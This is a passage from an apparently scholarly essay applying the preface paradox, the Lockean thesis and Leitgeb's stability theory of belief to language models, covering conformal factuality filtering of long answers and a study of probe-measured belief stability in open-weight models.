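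A better version of the objection is that the model may be unable to distinguish remembering a fact from guessing it. A person can usually tell whether she remembers reading that someone was Swedish or is guessing from the name, and she can add "probably" when she is guessing. If only a probability of 0.9 reaches a model's output, the model can't follow a rule that requires this distinction. The results of Saynova and colleagues suggest that models may contain the information needed to make it, but not that they use this information when deciding how firmly to answer. Even a model that did use it, and believed nothing on the basis of surnames or other base rates, could have good reason to think that some of its beliefs were false, because biographies contain mistakes too.

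## What does the preface paradox show about long answers?

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who has good evidence for every claim in her new book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and admits in the preface, that this book contains a mistake. If the claims are s₁ to sₙ, she is denying "s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ". She knows her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson called such an author "rational though inconsistent".

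In the lottery, one ticket has to win, so if you believe of each ticket that it will lose, one of those beliefs must be false, but a book could be free of errors. Each of the author's claims also has its own support, such as a letter or a parish record, whereas only the odds support the belief that a ticket will lose. Someone who agrees with Buchak that bare statistics can't justify outright belief can therefore dismiss the lottery beliefs but has to keep the author's. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* finds preface-style paradoxes more compelling than lotteries.

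One could instead doubt the belief stated in the preface, which rests on a track record. Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, points out that authors hardly ever write "This book contains errors", but rather that there are "bound to be" some or "undoubtedly" are. Kim compares this to a physics student who says, "But surely quantum mechanics is false." The student has no evidence against the theory, but uses "surely" to appeal to evidence he expects to exist, and would sound odd without it. On this account, a responsible author wouldn't be rational to believe outright that her book contains errors, so the inconsistency disappears. A defender of the Lockean thesis can't use this solution, because a high enough rational credence in an error makes the belief rational however the author words her preface.

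Makinson tentatively concluded from the example that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the whole set is not. He accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that she must change her beliefs for the set to be rational. Her evidence does not indicate which ones to change.

### Fifty claims at 0.99

A language model's long answer resembles a short book. Suppose a user asks for the history of the bridge, and the model replies with 50 claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. If they aren't independent, the probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99. It is lowest if no two claims can be false together, because the 50 chances of error then add up to 0.50. It is highest if the claims are all true or all false together, as they might be if the only risk is that the model has described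 the wrong bridge.

| Claims at 0.99 each | All true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.99, the model believes each of the 50 claims. If they are independent, the probability that the answer contains an error is 0.395, so the model suspends judgment about whether all the claims are true. Its beliefs are consistent but not closed under conjunction. With 200 independent claims, the probability of an error is 0.87, which is still below the threshold. Makinson's author believes that his book contains an error, but the model doesn't believe this about its answer until it has made 459 independent claims, or 99 if no two claims can be false together. With a threshold of 0.9 and a credence of 0.9 in each claim, it takes only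 22 independent claims.

### Each sentence or the whole answer?

The model believes each of its 50 claims but not their conjunction, so it asserts something it doesn't believe only if it asserts the conjunction.

In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has just finished a series of lectures. Professor Socrates gets her to agree that she believes everything she claimed. He concludes that she has effectively claimed to have made no errors, and calls her arrogant. Clarke finds the accusation absurd. Jennifer can reasonably reply that she made many claims about history and none about whether she got them all right. It is sometimes fair to object "So you're saying that q" when q follows from what someone said, but the objection fails here.

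If we treat the model like Jennifer, it has made 50 assertions about the bridge but none about the whole list. That changes if the user asks, "Is all of that correct?" and the model says yes, or if the model draws a conclusion that depends on every claim. Suppose it adds up 50 payments to find what the bridge cost. It may believe each figure at 0.99, but if the figures are independent, it should be only about 60 per cent confident that all of them are correct. If it states the total without qualification, it could be asserting something it doesn't believe, even though it believes every premise.

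Tests of factual accuracy differ in the same way. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into small factual claims and checks each one against a source. An answer with 49 correct claims out of 50 scores 98 per cent, but it fails a test that requires every claim to be correct. The percentage is more useful to someone who wants one fact from the answer, and the stricter test to someone who will publish all of it.

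### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method for making whole answers correct at a chosen rate by deleting their least certain claims. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores of unknown quality into a guarantee by checking them against labelled examples. For a target of 80 per cent, it works as follows:

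1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. In the best-performing version, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of calibration answers as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff above which every claim is correct.
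4. The method ranks these cutoffs from lowest to highest. With n calibration answers and an allowed error rate of α, it selects the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 25 answers and α = 0.2, that is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, so it selects the 21st.
5. When the model answers a new question, the method deletes every claim that scores below the selected cutoff and joins the rest into a new answer.

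The guarantee comes from ranking the cutoffs. If the new question comes from the same source as the 25 calibration questions, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to take any of the 26 places when ranked with theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the selected cutoff is therefore 21/26, or about 0.81. This holds whether or not the claims are independent, because the method calibrates on whole answers.

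Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no incorrect claims from about 25 per cent to about 80 per cent. On mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

The shorter answers are less specific. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and award nominations but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. An answer listing four people called John Estes kept only a blues musician. In the extreme case, the method deletes everything and the empty answer counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is correct, but found that it helped little.

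The 80 per cent is an average over questions, so the method could achieve 95 per cent for famous people and 65 per cent for obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that aims for guarantees across different groups of prompts. Noh, Lee and colleagues also calibrate separately by group in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026). They object that earlier methods discard many true claims, and they combine several models to score claims more accurately. They treat the factuality of an answer as the product of its claims' scores, much as 0.605 is the product of 50 credences. In their experiments, their method kept substantially more claims while meeting the chosen target.

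Deleting claims one at a time can also ruin an argument by removing a step that later steps rely on. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from a problem about points on a straight line. The original method removes the incorrect steps from a solution, but it also removes a correct equation and keeps the step beginning "Setting these equal", which relies on that equation. Their method requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. A model maps which claims depend on which, and the method keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. It reached 90 per cent on this stricter standard while keeping at least 80 per cent of the claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the guarantee assumes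 access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

Models that look up documents before answering have the same trade-off. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies answers based on several rounds of searching, and notes that stricter targets generally leave fewer claims or an empty answer. According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the filter's success depends critically on the scores, which are meant to reflect how well the reference material supports what the model wrote.

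A developer can raise the selected cutoff without changing the model's confidence in any claim, so the cutoff, like an examiner's confidence target, isn't a threshold for belief. The method lets a model assert a whole answer with known reliability, but it omits claims the model may well believe.

### The review paradox

For someone who gives up closure under conjunction, believing every claim but not the whole book is no problem. Hannes Leitgeb argues in *The Review Paradox* (2013) that giving up closure has a further cost, which appears when the believer learns something new. The argument needs three assumptions:

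- When someone learns A for certain, her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given A.
- Learning something she already believes doesn't change which propositions she believes.
- If she has the same credence in two propositions, she believes both or neither.

Suppose an author believes A and believes B, and a trustworthy reviewer then confirms A. She is now certain of A, so her credence in "A and B" equals her credence in B. By the second assumption, she still believes B, so by the third she believes "A and B". But the review didn't change what she believes, so she must have believed "A and B" before she read it. Closure follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the assumptions.

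A defender of the Lockean thesis with a fixed threshold and ordinary probabilistic learning has to accept a strange result: having one belief confirmed can force someone to give up another. Take a threshold of 0.9 and a fair lottery with ten tickets. Someone believes that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose. She then learns that ticket 1 has lost. The probability that ticket 2 will lose falls from 9/10 to 8/9, just below the threshold, so she has to give up that belief.

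She could reply that going from 0.9 to certainty gives her new information, so her other beliefs may have to change. That is fair, but then she can't plan from her beliefs alone, because learning that one of them is correct may force her to change the plan. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* argues that giving up closure is less harmful than people usually think. It proposes confidence levels, defined by probabilities, that in ordinary cases let people reason with conjunctions without accepting closure in general.

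Leitgeb's argument is about rational people, and extending it to language models is an inference. A model generates each sentence given the ones it has already written. Suppose it writes, with a credence of 0.9, that a bridge opened in 1932, and then writes that the bridge turned 50 in 1982. The second sentence is almost certain given the first, but on its own it is no more probable than the 1932 date. A tester who treats the second sentence's probability in that position as the model's confidence in it will therefore overestimate that confidence.

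The model is in some ways like an author who treats A as settled after a review, except that no reviewer has confirmed A and the model has only written it down. Conditioning on a sentence in the text also isn't the same as conditioning on its truth, since a model can write a date and then correct it. If the model does treat its earlier claims as settled, each new claim may look safe while the whole answer becomes less likely to be correct. When each of 50 claims has a probability of 0.99 given that all the earlier ones are true, the probability that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, whether or not the claims are independent.

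### Does a general warning make the claims insincere?

Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. This claim is weaker than the one in Makinson's preface, because "may" doesn't imply that there are any mistakes. Makinson distinguished his paradox from an older puzzle about how someone can claim to believe that a train leaves at 10.15 while admitting that she might be mistaken. Anyone whose credence is below 1 could be wrong, so on the Lockean thesis the notice is compatible with believing every claim in the answer.

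A model could also say outright that its answer contains an error, which would arguably make its other claims insincere. Kim remarks that an author who is certain that there are errors seems dishonest or irresponsible if she makes every claim without qualification. Clarke thinks that what someone believes depends on which possibilities she takes seriously. Jennifer can ignore her general fallibility while writing a chapter and believe what she writes, but she can't ignore it while writing the preface, where she believes only that each claim is probably true. Clarke mentions that disclaimers like the one in her preface are relatively rare in works as short as a journal article. A model's answer is usually shorter still, and its warning may be one line below the claims, so it is harder to say that the context has changed.

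But suppose a model with a threshold of 0.99 asserts 459 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99. It believes every claim it asserts, and it also believes that at least one of them is false. It disbelieves only their conjunction, which it never asserted. Clarke also argues that readers needn't be misled, because they don't take a flat statement in a history book to rule out the ordinary fallibility of historians. The author can therefore omit "probably" from each sentence.

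The second case is stronger, at least if the Lockean thesis is right. A general warning appropriately lowers the reader's confidence in the whole answer, and each claim remains as sincere as before.

By the same reasoning, the warning can't make an insincere claim sincere. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.99 in 49 of its claims about the bridge but only 0.4 in the name it gives for the architect. It doesn't believe that claim at any threshold above one half. If it states the name as flatly as everything else and adds that the answer may contain errors, the reader can't tell which claim the model doesn't believe, because the warning applies equally to all 50. The model could have shown its doubt about the name by writing "The architect was possibly Porter."

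## Does stably high probability solve the problem?

Kyburg and Foley kept the threshold and gave up closure under conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb, whose review paradox was meant to show the price of giving up closure, tries to keep both. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, asks when one person can meet three requirements together:

- Her credences obey the laws of probability.
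- Her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- She believes a proposition if and only if its probability reaches a threshold above one half.

A threshold that fails for one set of credences, as in the lottery paradox, may work for another. For example, a threshold of 0.99 works for someone who is 99.5 per cent sure that a shop is open and has no other doubts. Leitgeb's theory identifies the thresholds that work for a given set of credences.

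### Probability that survives suppositions

Leitgeb treats a proposition as a set of possibilities. If a tunnel opened in one of the years from 1901 to 1904, "it opened before 1903" is the set containing 1901 and 1902. Two propositions are compatible if they have a possibility in common. Writing P(X | Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y is true, he defines stability for a bound r:

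X is stable for r if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above 0.

The idea is close to what the philosopher Brian Skyrms called resiliency. If r is 1/2, a stable proposition stays more likely than not under every such supposition.

If the number of possibilities is finite, we don't have to check every Y, because only the least favourable suppositions matter. These keep everything outside X and remove all of X except a single possibility, w. The probability of X is then

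P(w) / (P(w) + P(not X))

which is above 1/2 exactly when P(w) is greater than P(not X). So a proposition with a probability below 1 is stable for 1/2 if and only if each possibility inside it is more probable than everything outside it put together. A proposition with a probability of 1 is always stable, because no supposition with a positive probability can lower it.

Suppose a historian's credences about the year the tunnel opened are 0.60 for 1901, 0.25 for 1902, 0.10 for 1903 and 0.05 for 1904. The proposition "1901 or 1902" has a probability of 0.85. It is stable because 1902, the less probable of the two years, is still more probable than 1903 and 1904 together (0.25 against 0.15). If she supposes that the tunnel did not open in 1901, the probability of "1901 or 1902" falls to 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, which is still above one half.

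With a threshold of 0.85, she believes only "1901 or 1902" and whatever follows from it, so her beliefs are closed under conjunction. With a threshold of 0.90, she believes "1901, 1902 or 1903", which has a probability of 0.95, and "1901, 1902 or 1904", which has a probability of 0.90. Together these imply "1901 or 1902", but she doesn't believe that because its probability is only 0.85. Raising the threshold slightly above 0.90 restores closure, because she then no longer believes "1901, 1902 or 1904".

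| Her strongest belief | Its probability | Thresholds that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0.60 | Above 0.50, up to 0.60 |
| 1901 or 1902 | 0.85 | Above 0.75, up to 0.85 |
| 1901, 1902 or 1903 | 0.95 | Above 0.90, up to 0.95 |
| One of the four years | 1 | Above 0.95, up to 1 |

Any threshold in the gaps between these ranges breaks closure.

Leitgeb proves that the same holds in general. Call the conjunction of everything a person believes her strongest belief. If her credences obey the laws of probability, two conditions are equivalent: (1) her beliefs are consistent and closed, her strongest belief has a probability above 1/2, and she believes every proposition at least as probable as that belief; (2) her strongest belief is stable for 1/2, and she believes exactly what follows from it. (In the second condition, if her strongest belief has probability 1, it must also be the strongest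 proposition with probability 1.) Either condition implies the full Lockean thesis, with the probability of her strongest belief as the threshold.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, start with the threshold instead and ask when the beliefs it produces are deductively closed. They reach the same comparison between each possibility inside the strongest belief and everything outside it. They also show how to revise a person's probabilities so that a set of beliefs that wasn't closed becomes closed, with as few changes to the beliefs as possible.

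### Learning without losing beliefs

With a fixed threshold of 0.9, someone who learned that one lottery ticket had lost could be forced to stop believing that another would lose. Stability prevents this. When the historian learns something compatible with her strongest belief, she may rule out possibilities both inside and outside that belief. But each possibility left inside is still more probable than all those left outside combined, so she can keep all her beliefs.

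She may, however, gain beliefs that don't follow from her old ones and the new information. Suppose she assigns credences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the tunnel having opened in each of four successive years. The strongest stable proposition is that it opened in one of the first three. She then learns that it didn't open in the second. Her old belief and this news imply only that it opened in the first or the third. But the first year now has a probability of 0.40/0.70, about 0.57, so it is stable by itself. If she always believes the strongest stable proposition, she now believes that the tunnel opened in the first year.

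This conflicts with the standard logical theory of belief revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. According to AGM, someone who learns something compatible with her beliefs should add it and draw the consequences, and do no more. Mierzewski (2018), in *Probabilistic Stability*, explains that, by a theorem of Lin and Kelly, no well-behaved rule for turning credences into beliefs, including Leitgeb's, makes AGM revision always agree with ordinary probabilistic learning.

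Leitgeb's theory does allow the historian to stop at "the first or the third", since that is also stable. Her threshold would then be about 0.86. But another historian with the same credences, who had never held the earlier belief, could settle on the first year. Each historian's beliefs would depend on her past beliefs as well as her present credences.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

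In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a probability of 0.001 of winning. Any proposition that rules out even one ticket fails the stability test, because the tickets it rules out have a combined probability of at least 0.001, and no ticket it allows has a higher probability. Only the proposition that some ticket will win, which is certain, is stable. Someone who divides the possibilities by ticket therefore suspends judgment about whether any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise. Leitgeb thinks this is the right result, because equal credences offer little guidance about what to believe.

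But suppose she wonders only whether ticket 7 will win. She now considers two possibilities, "ticket 7 wins" with probability 0.001 and "ticket 7 loses" with probability 0.999. The second is stable, so she can believe it. Her credence that ticket 7 will lose was 0.999 all along, and only her way of dividing the possibilities has changed.

One might accept this for lotteries, where people do waver between "it'll lose" and "it could be the one". Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, gives an example where it is harder to accept. An agent distinguishes four possibilities with probabilities of 0.44, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.06, and a proposition p is true in the first two. The less probable of these, at 0.32, is more probable than the two possibilities outside p together, at 0.24, so p is stable and she can believe it. She then considers whether a fair coin, unrelated to p, landed heads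 or tails. This splits each possibility in half. The less probable p-possibilities now have 0.16 each, while those outside p still have 0.24 together. Her credence in p is still 0.76, but she can no longer believe it. In the tunnel example, where the credences are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, considering one such coin rules out every belief short of certainty.

Staffel also reports a general result by Schurz. Suppose the threshold is t and an irrelevant question splits every possibility n ways. If n is at least t/(1 − t), some of the original beliefs are lost. For a strongest belief with a probability of 0.99, this minimum is 99, so thinking about an unrelated lottery with 99 tickets is enough for it to be lost.

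Günther's *Probability of Guilt* uses Leitgeb's theory to explain when a court should find a defendant guilty. Günther concedes that the objection is formally correct, but answers that a rational judge wouldn't consider the coin. She should set aside irrelevant possibilities and deliberate with the coarsest division of the possibilities that omits nothing relevant. He points out that Leitgeb's 2017 book already refers to "contextually determined partitions", or divisions that depend on the context.

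This answer works for the coin but not for every finer division. Suppose someone asks the historian in which month the tunnel opened, and she considers the twelve months within each year equally likely. Each month of 1901 has a probability of 0.05, and each month of 1904 has about 0.004. Over these 48 months, no proposition with a probability below 1 is stable, so she can't even believe that the tunnel opened before 1904, though her credence in that is 0.95. She can't dismiss the months as irrelevant, because she was asked about them. To keep her belief about the year, she has to treat the year and the month as separate questions. People often do this, but then the closure that Leitgeb secured applies only within each question.

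### A moving threshold and too little belief

On Leitgeb's theory, no single threshold works for every topic. With a threshold of 0.85, the historian's beliefs about the tunnel are closed, but in a fair lottery with ten tickets she would believe of each ticket that it will lose.

Leitgeb accepts that a person's probabilities partly determine her threshold. They needn't determine it completely, since the historian has four stable propositions to choose from. According to Staffel, Leitgeb's 2013 version selects the strongest, so the historian would believe that the tunnel opened in 1901. In his later version, the choice depends on her attention, her interests and the stakes, so she might believe only "1901, 1902 or 1903" when the stakes are high. That brings back the difficulties of letting belief vary with the stakes. Still, anyone who accepts that thresholds vary with context has little reason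 to object if a person's probabilities restrict which threshold she can choose.

Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, compares the theory with a rival by Lin and Kelly, and argues that Leitgeb's may be too sceptical for real life. A bound that Flaminio and colleagues derive helps to explain the worry. If someone's strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, each of them must be more probable than everything she has ruled out. Adding them up gives P(X) > n(1 − P(X)), and therefore

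P(X) > n/(n + 1)

A belief that leaves nine possibilities open needs a probability above 0.9, and a belief that leaves 99 open needs one above 0.99. Ordinary beliefs leave many possibilities open. For example, someone may believe that her neighbour is on holiday with no idea which of a hundred places he has gone to.

Long answers illustrate the problem, though applying the theory to them is an extrapolation. Suppose a language model makes 50 independent claims with a credence of 0.99 in each, and the possibilities are all the combinations of true and false claims. The probability that every claim is true is then 0.605. Because this is above one half, the proposition "every claim is true" is stable, and if the model believes the strongest stable proposition, it believes that its answer contains no errors. The same holds for up to 68 claims, where the probability is 0.505.

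With 69 claims, it falls to 0.4998. The strongest stable proposition is now that at least two of the 69 claims are true. Anything stronger would rule out combinations of true and false claims whose total probability is at least that of some combination it leaves open. The 69th claim therefore takes the model from believing its entire answer to believing almost nothing about it, although its credence in each claim hasn't changed. With 200 claims, the model can believe only that at least one is true.

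A defender could reply that the model should consider each claim separately, as true or false. It would then believe each of the 200 claims at 0.99. But these beliefs wouldn't combine into a belief that the whole answer is correct. Philosophers who give up closure said the same about the preface paradox.

### Lotteries that aren't fair

The theory has more success with Buchak's bus cases, at least at first. In Staffel's version, the rational credence that a blue bus hit your car is 0.9 in both the statistical case and the witness case.

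If there are 100 buses, 90 blue and ten red, it is natural to treat the statistical case as a lottery in which each bus has a probability of 0.01. "A blue bus did it" is then unstable, because each blue bus is less probable than the ten red buses combined, at 0.10. In the witness case, it is more natural to consider just two possibilities, blue at 0.9 and red at 0.1, which makes "blue" stable. The theory can therefore permit belief based on the witness but not on the statistics, even though the credence is 0.9 in both cases.

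This depends on each bus being equally likely to have hit the car. Staffel's counterexample is a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The first two tickets form a stable set, since even the second is more likely to win (0.30) than the other four combined (0.20). If the third ticket's owner has as her strongest belief that one of those two will win, she can believe her own ticket will lose, with credence 0.89. The owner of a ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets can't believe hers will lose if she divides the possibilities by ticket, although she would be much more likely to be right.

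Staffel then applies the same numbers to a different case. Six people watched a football match, and exactly one of them got in by jumping the fence. All you know about them is where they sat. In the first person's section, 50 per cent of the spectators were fence-jumpers, in the second person's 30 per cent, and so on down to 1 per cent. With these percentages as the probabilities of guilt, the theory lets you rule out four of the six from statistics alone.

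Those probabilities aren't quite right. If each person's chance of jumping was independent of the others' before you learned that exactly one did it, the first person's probability of guilt is about 0.61. That is stable by itself, so the theory would even let you believe that this person is guilty, which strengthens Staffel's objection.

Leitgeb could require certainty whenever someone has only statistical evidence, since his later version lets the context set the threshold. Staffel replies that the context alone would then rule out belief. Stability also seems unnecessary for belief, not just insufficient, because in Staffel's coin example, thinking about the coin shouldn't make it irrational to believe p.

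Günther defends the theory by denying that uneven statistics are purely statistical evidence. On his account, evidence is purely statistical when it makes all possibilities equally likely, and evidence that favours some of them can count as individual. If there were only two suspects, one from a section where 99 per cent jumped the fence and one from a section where 1 per cent did, he would see nothing irrational in believing that the first is guilty.

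His criterion therefore allows the higher rate of phone theft among men to count as individual evidence against Jake in Buchak's stolen-phone example, a verdict her cases were meant to rule out. Anyone who thinks Jake has a fair complaint will find this unacceptable. Someone who doesn't has little reason to be troubled by Staffel's uneven lottery, but still has to account for the coin case.

### Yes-or-no questions and lists of options

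These philosophers were discussing rational people, so what follows for language models is an inference. The most direct consequence concerns the format of a question. Suppose a model has credences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in four possible answers, A to D, and is certain that one of them is right. A tester can show it the whole list or ask about each option separately, as in "Is it A?" If the format determines how the possibilities are divided, and the model believes the strongest stable proposition each time, the results are:

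| Option | Credence | Asked "Is it this one?" | Shown all four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Believes it is wrong (0.60) | Suspends judgment |
| B | 0.30 | Believes it is wrong (0.70) | Suspends judgment |
| C | 0.20 | Believes it is wrong (0.80) | Suspends judgment |
| D | 0.10 | Believes it is wrong (0.90) | Believes it is wrong |

Across the four yes-or-no questions, the model believes each option to be wrong, although it is certain that one is right. This is the lottery paradox again, spread over several questions. Leitgeb's theory avoids a contradiction by treating each question as a separate context, which seems reasonable if the questions come in separate conversations. But if a user asks all four in one conversation, the earlier questions are still part of the model's input when it answers the last. If we then take the possibilities to include all four options, the model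 has lost its beliefs that A, B and C were wrong just because it was asked more questions, without any new evidence.

This affects judgments of sincerity. If the model says "No" to "Is it C?", its answer expresses a belief when the possibilities are divided two ways, but not when they are divided four ways. A tester who uses Leitgeb's theory therefore has to state both how the possibilities are divided and how the credences were measured. The tester also can't assume that the credences stay the same when the format changes, because a real model might give C a probability of 0.20 in the list and 0.35 when asked about it separately.

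Wording creates a similar problem. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "1932", 0.2 to "March 1932" and 0.3 to other years. If the tester treats each wording as a separate possibility, the year 1932 is unstable, because the 0.2 for "March 1932" is less than the 0.3 for other years. If the tester first groups the two 1932 answers, the year has a probability of 0.7 and is stable. For a question about the year, the month is as irrelevant as Staffel's coin, so Günther's advice supports grouping the answers.

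Even after the division is settled, the test is only a calculation on one set of probabilities. It shows how confident the model would be in X after learning Y if its confidence changed from P(X) to P(X | Y), as the laws of probability require. A model might pass the test and still abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and researchers can find that out only by changing the prompt.

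## Are language models' beliefs stable?

Leitgeb requires a belief's probability to stay high under every supposition compatible with the belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn this requirement into a measure by calculating the share of those suppositions under which the probability stays high, so a belief can be more or less stable. They applied the measure to 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

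Dies and colleagues use statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true ("The city of Surat is located in India"), some are false, and some use invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). A model ought to suspend judgment about the invented ones. The probe, from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, turns a model's activations for a statement into probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1. Dies and colleagues count the model as believing the statement if "true" has the highest probability, even if the statement is false. They count it as disbelieving the statement if "false" has the highest, and as suspending judgment if "neither" does.

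For each model and subject, the threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. The stability of a belief P is then

stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other test statements on the same subject that the model doesn't disbelieve. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, believed 629 statements about cities and suspended judgment on another 584, so there were 1,212 suppositions for each belief. Its threshold was 0.543, so a belief whose probability stayed above that under 909 of the suppositions would have a stability of 0.75.

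To estimate Pr(P | x), they joined the two statements into one sentence, "Given x, P", and applied a second probe to the model's activations for that sentence. They trained this probe on 6,750 similar sentences, made from other statements whose truth they knew. They gave each training sentence the same label as P if x was true or invented, and the label "neither" if x was false. They used the probability that this probe assigned to "true" as Pr(P | x).

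### What the scores predict

| Subject | Typical stability | Variation in stability explained by probability | Models whose less stable beliefs moved more | 95% interval wholly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Medical indications | 0.71 | 39% | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 47% | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Typical stability is the median of the models' average stabilities. The third column gives the median share of the variation in stability that a flexible curve could predict from a belief's probability alone. More than half of the variation remains unexplained. The unexplained part isn't all noise, because models tended to agree about which beliefs were unusually stable for their probability, though only modestly (median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31). Dies and colleagues caution that some of this agreement could arise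 because every model received the same statements and the same kind of probe. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

The last two columns come from a behavioural test. The researchers paired beliefs with nearly the same probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false. They then challenged its answer three times, with lines such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" Movement is the average change, up or down, in the probability of the first answer after each challenge. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.90 and then 0.80, the movement would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.08.

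On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Thirty-six independent coin tosses would give 30 or more heads about once in 29,000 tries, but the combinations aren't independent, since the same models and statements recur. The differences were also small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference lay wholly above zero in 11 combinations and wholly below it in one, and none of the 11 involved either of the two largest models. A model that became more confident when challenged would also count as having moved. The test is therefore some evidence that stability predicts how much a model's confidence fluctuates, and weaker evidence that it predicts which beliefs the model will give up.

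### How close is this to Leitgeb's theory?

On the Lockean thesis, the threshold determines what a model believes, but this study uses a probe to determine the model's beliefs and then derives the threshold from the results. Every belief therefore reaches the threshold by definition, so the study can't test whether belief requires a high probability.

The threshold can also be very low, because with three options the most probable one needs only slightly more than a third of the probability. The lowest threshold was 0.357, for Mistral 7B on medicines, and at least 20 of the 36 were below one half. If a statement had probabilities of 0.40 for "true", 0.45 for "neither" and 0.15 for "false", its probability of being true would exceed the 0.357 threshold, but the model would suspend judgment because "neither" is more probable. Leitgeb's theory requires a threshold above one half. Dies and colleagues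 reply that their threshold describes where a particular probe's cutoff falls for a particular model, and that they don't offer it as a standard of rationality.

The suppositions differ too. Leitgeb's include combinations such as "the tunnel opened in 1902, 1903 or 1904", which are often what makes a belief unstable, while the study uses single statements, most of which have no bearing on P. To explain why stability matters, Dies and colleagues imagine a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. On Leitgeb's theory, that one supposition could make the belief unstable. On the study's measure, a belief that failed under one of 1,212 suppositions would still score 0.999. Dies and colleagues weight all suppositions equally and acknowledge that other weightings would give different notions of stability.

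The second probe also probably doesn't measure conditional probability. Its training labels don't depend on whether x is evidence for P. A probe that reproduced them perfectly would give almost every true belief a stability near 1, because "Given x, P" has the same label as P unless x is false. A low score for a true belief may therefore show mainly that mentioning x disturbs the model's activations or makes the probe less accurate.

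Even if the probabilities were perfectly consistent with each other, the rule behind the labels would make the probability of "true" for "Given x, P" the probability that P is true and x isn't false. Suppose P has a probability of 0.95, and x is an unrelated statement about an invented city that gets 0.50 for "neither", 0.45 for "false" and 0.05 for "true". The probability of "true" for "Given x, P" would then be 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52. This is below Llama 3.1 8B's threshold, so supposing x would count against P even though the two are unrelated.

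Dies and colleagues chose this measure so that a shift from "true" towards "neither" would count against a belief. When they tried an alternative that considers only the cases where the conditional is true or false, stability scores bunched near 1 in all three subjects. The two versions ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, and less stable beliefs still moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations. They conclude that the ranking of beliefs is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that beliefs about cities survive 88 per cent of challenges.

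Leitgeb's theorem assumes that credences obey the laws of probability. For any model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of P and x obeyed the corresponding laws for three-valued statements exactly. Most were close, and the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Dies and colleagues argue that coherence is a useful standard for measuring models even if no model meets it. That seems reasonable, but they concede that a small adjustment could still change a stability score by moving probabilities across the threshold. They also checked coherence one pair at a time, which doesn't establish that all of a model's probabilities are coherent together. They did not test whether a model's beliefs are closed under conjunction, the property Leitgeb introduced stability to secure.

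### A hundred invented facts

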